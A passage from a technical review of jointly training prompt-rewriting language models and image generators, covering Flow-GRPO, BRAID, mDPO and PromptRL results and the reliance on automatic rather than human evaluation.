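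The experiments also show why the two models need to learn together. Image models trained by reinforcement learning on fixed prompts had become sensitive to wording. When a language model paraphrased the test prompts, the GenEval score of a Flow-GRPO model fell from 0.92 to 0.81, while the score of a Stable Diffusion 3 model without this training rose from 0.58 to 0.63. In image editing, adding an untrained prompt writer to FLUX.1-Kontext lowered its score from 1.19 to 1.01, but training the two models together raised it to 1.43.

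Joint training can make the generator dependent on the writer. Wang and colleagues normally generated two of the eight images in each group from the user's original prompt. When they generated none that way, the generator scored 0.83 on GenEval without the writer, instead of 0.94. When they generated one, it scored 0.77, which they attribute to the single original prompt consistently losing to the rewritten ones. A joint DPO dataset could have the same weakness if it contains only rewritten prompts.

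Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process*, extended joint training to several turns. Their model, BRAID, alternates between writing text and drawing images while working on a visual problem. They write the log-probability of a trajectory as a sum over tokens plus a sum over denoising steps, the decomposition that joint DPO needs. But they report that naively combining the two sums makes training collapse because the sums have incompatible scales.

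In theory, different scales are harmless for DPO, since the exact log-ratios add up to the right total for any weights. However, BRAID generates images by solving an ODE, so the probabilities of its denoising steps aren't well defined. Hu and colleagues therefore use an image loss that doesn't require probabilities. BRAID improved on its base model by an average of 5.73 points across seven benchmarks.

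### Human and automatic judgments

The evidence that joint training works comes almost entirely from automatic scores.

| Method | Training signal | Test |
|---|---|---|
| mDPO | Preferences of a multimodal model | GPT-4 and object labels; human experts for Bunny |
| UniRL-Zero | GenEval tasks | GenEval |
| PromptRL | GenEval, text recognition, PickScore | The same measures and other reward models |
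| BRAID | Correct answers and a model's ratings of images | Benchmarks with known answers |

Only the mDPO experiments include a direct human comparison. Experts judged Bunny's answers after mDPO to be at least as good as its answers after DPO on 89% of MMHalBench questions. That figure includes ties, so the mDPO answers were better less often than that. The experts did not judge LLaVA's answers.

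PromptRL's increase to 24.05 on PickScore is indirect evidence about human preferences, but PickScore was also the training reward. Liu and colleagues also trained against a reward model based on user preferences, and used a vision-language model to check whether images followed their prompts. A model trained with the joint objective in the appendix would learn directly from users' choices, so a fair test of that objective would also need new human judges.
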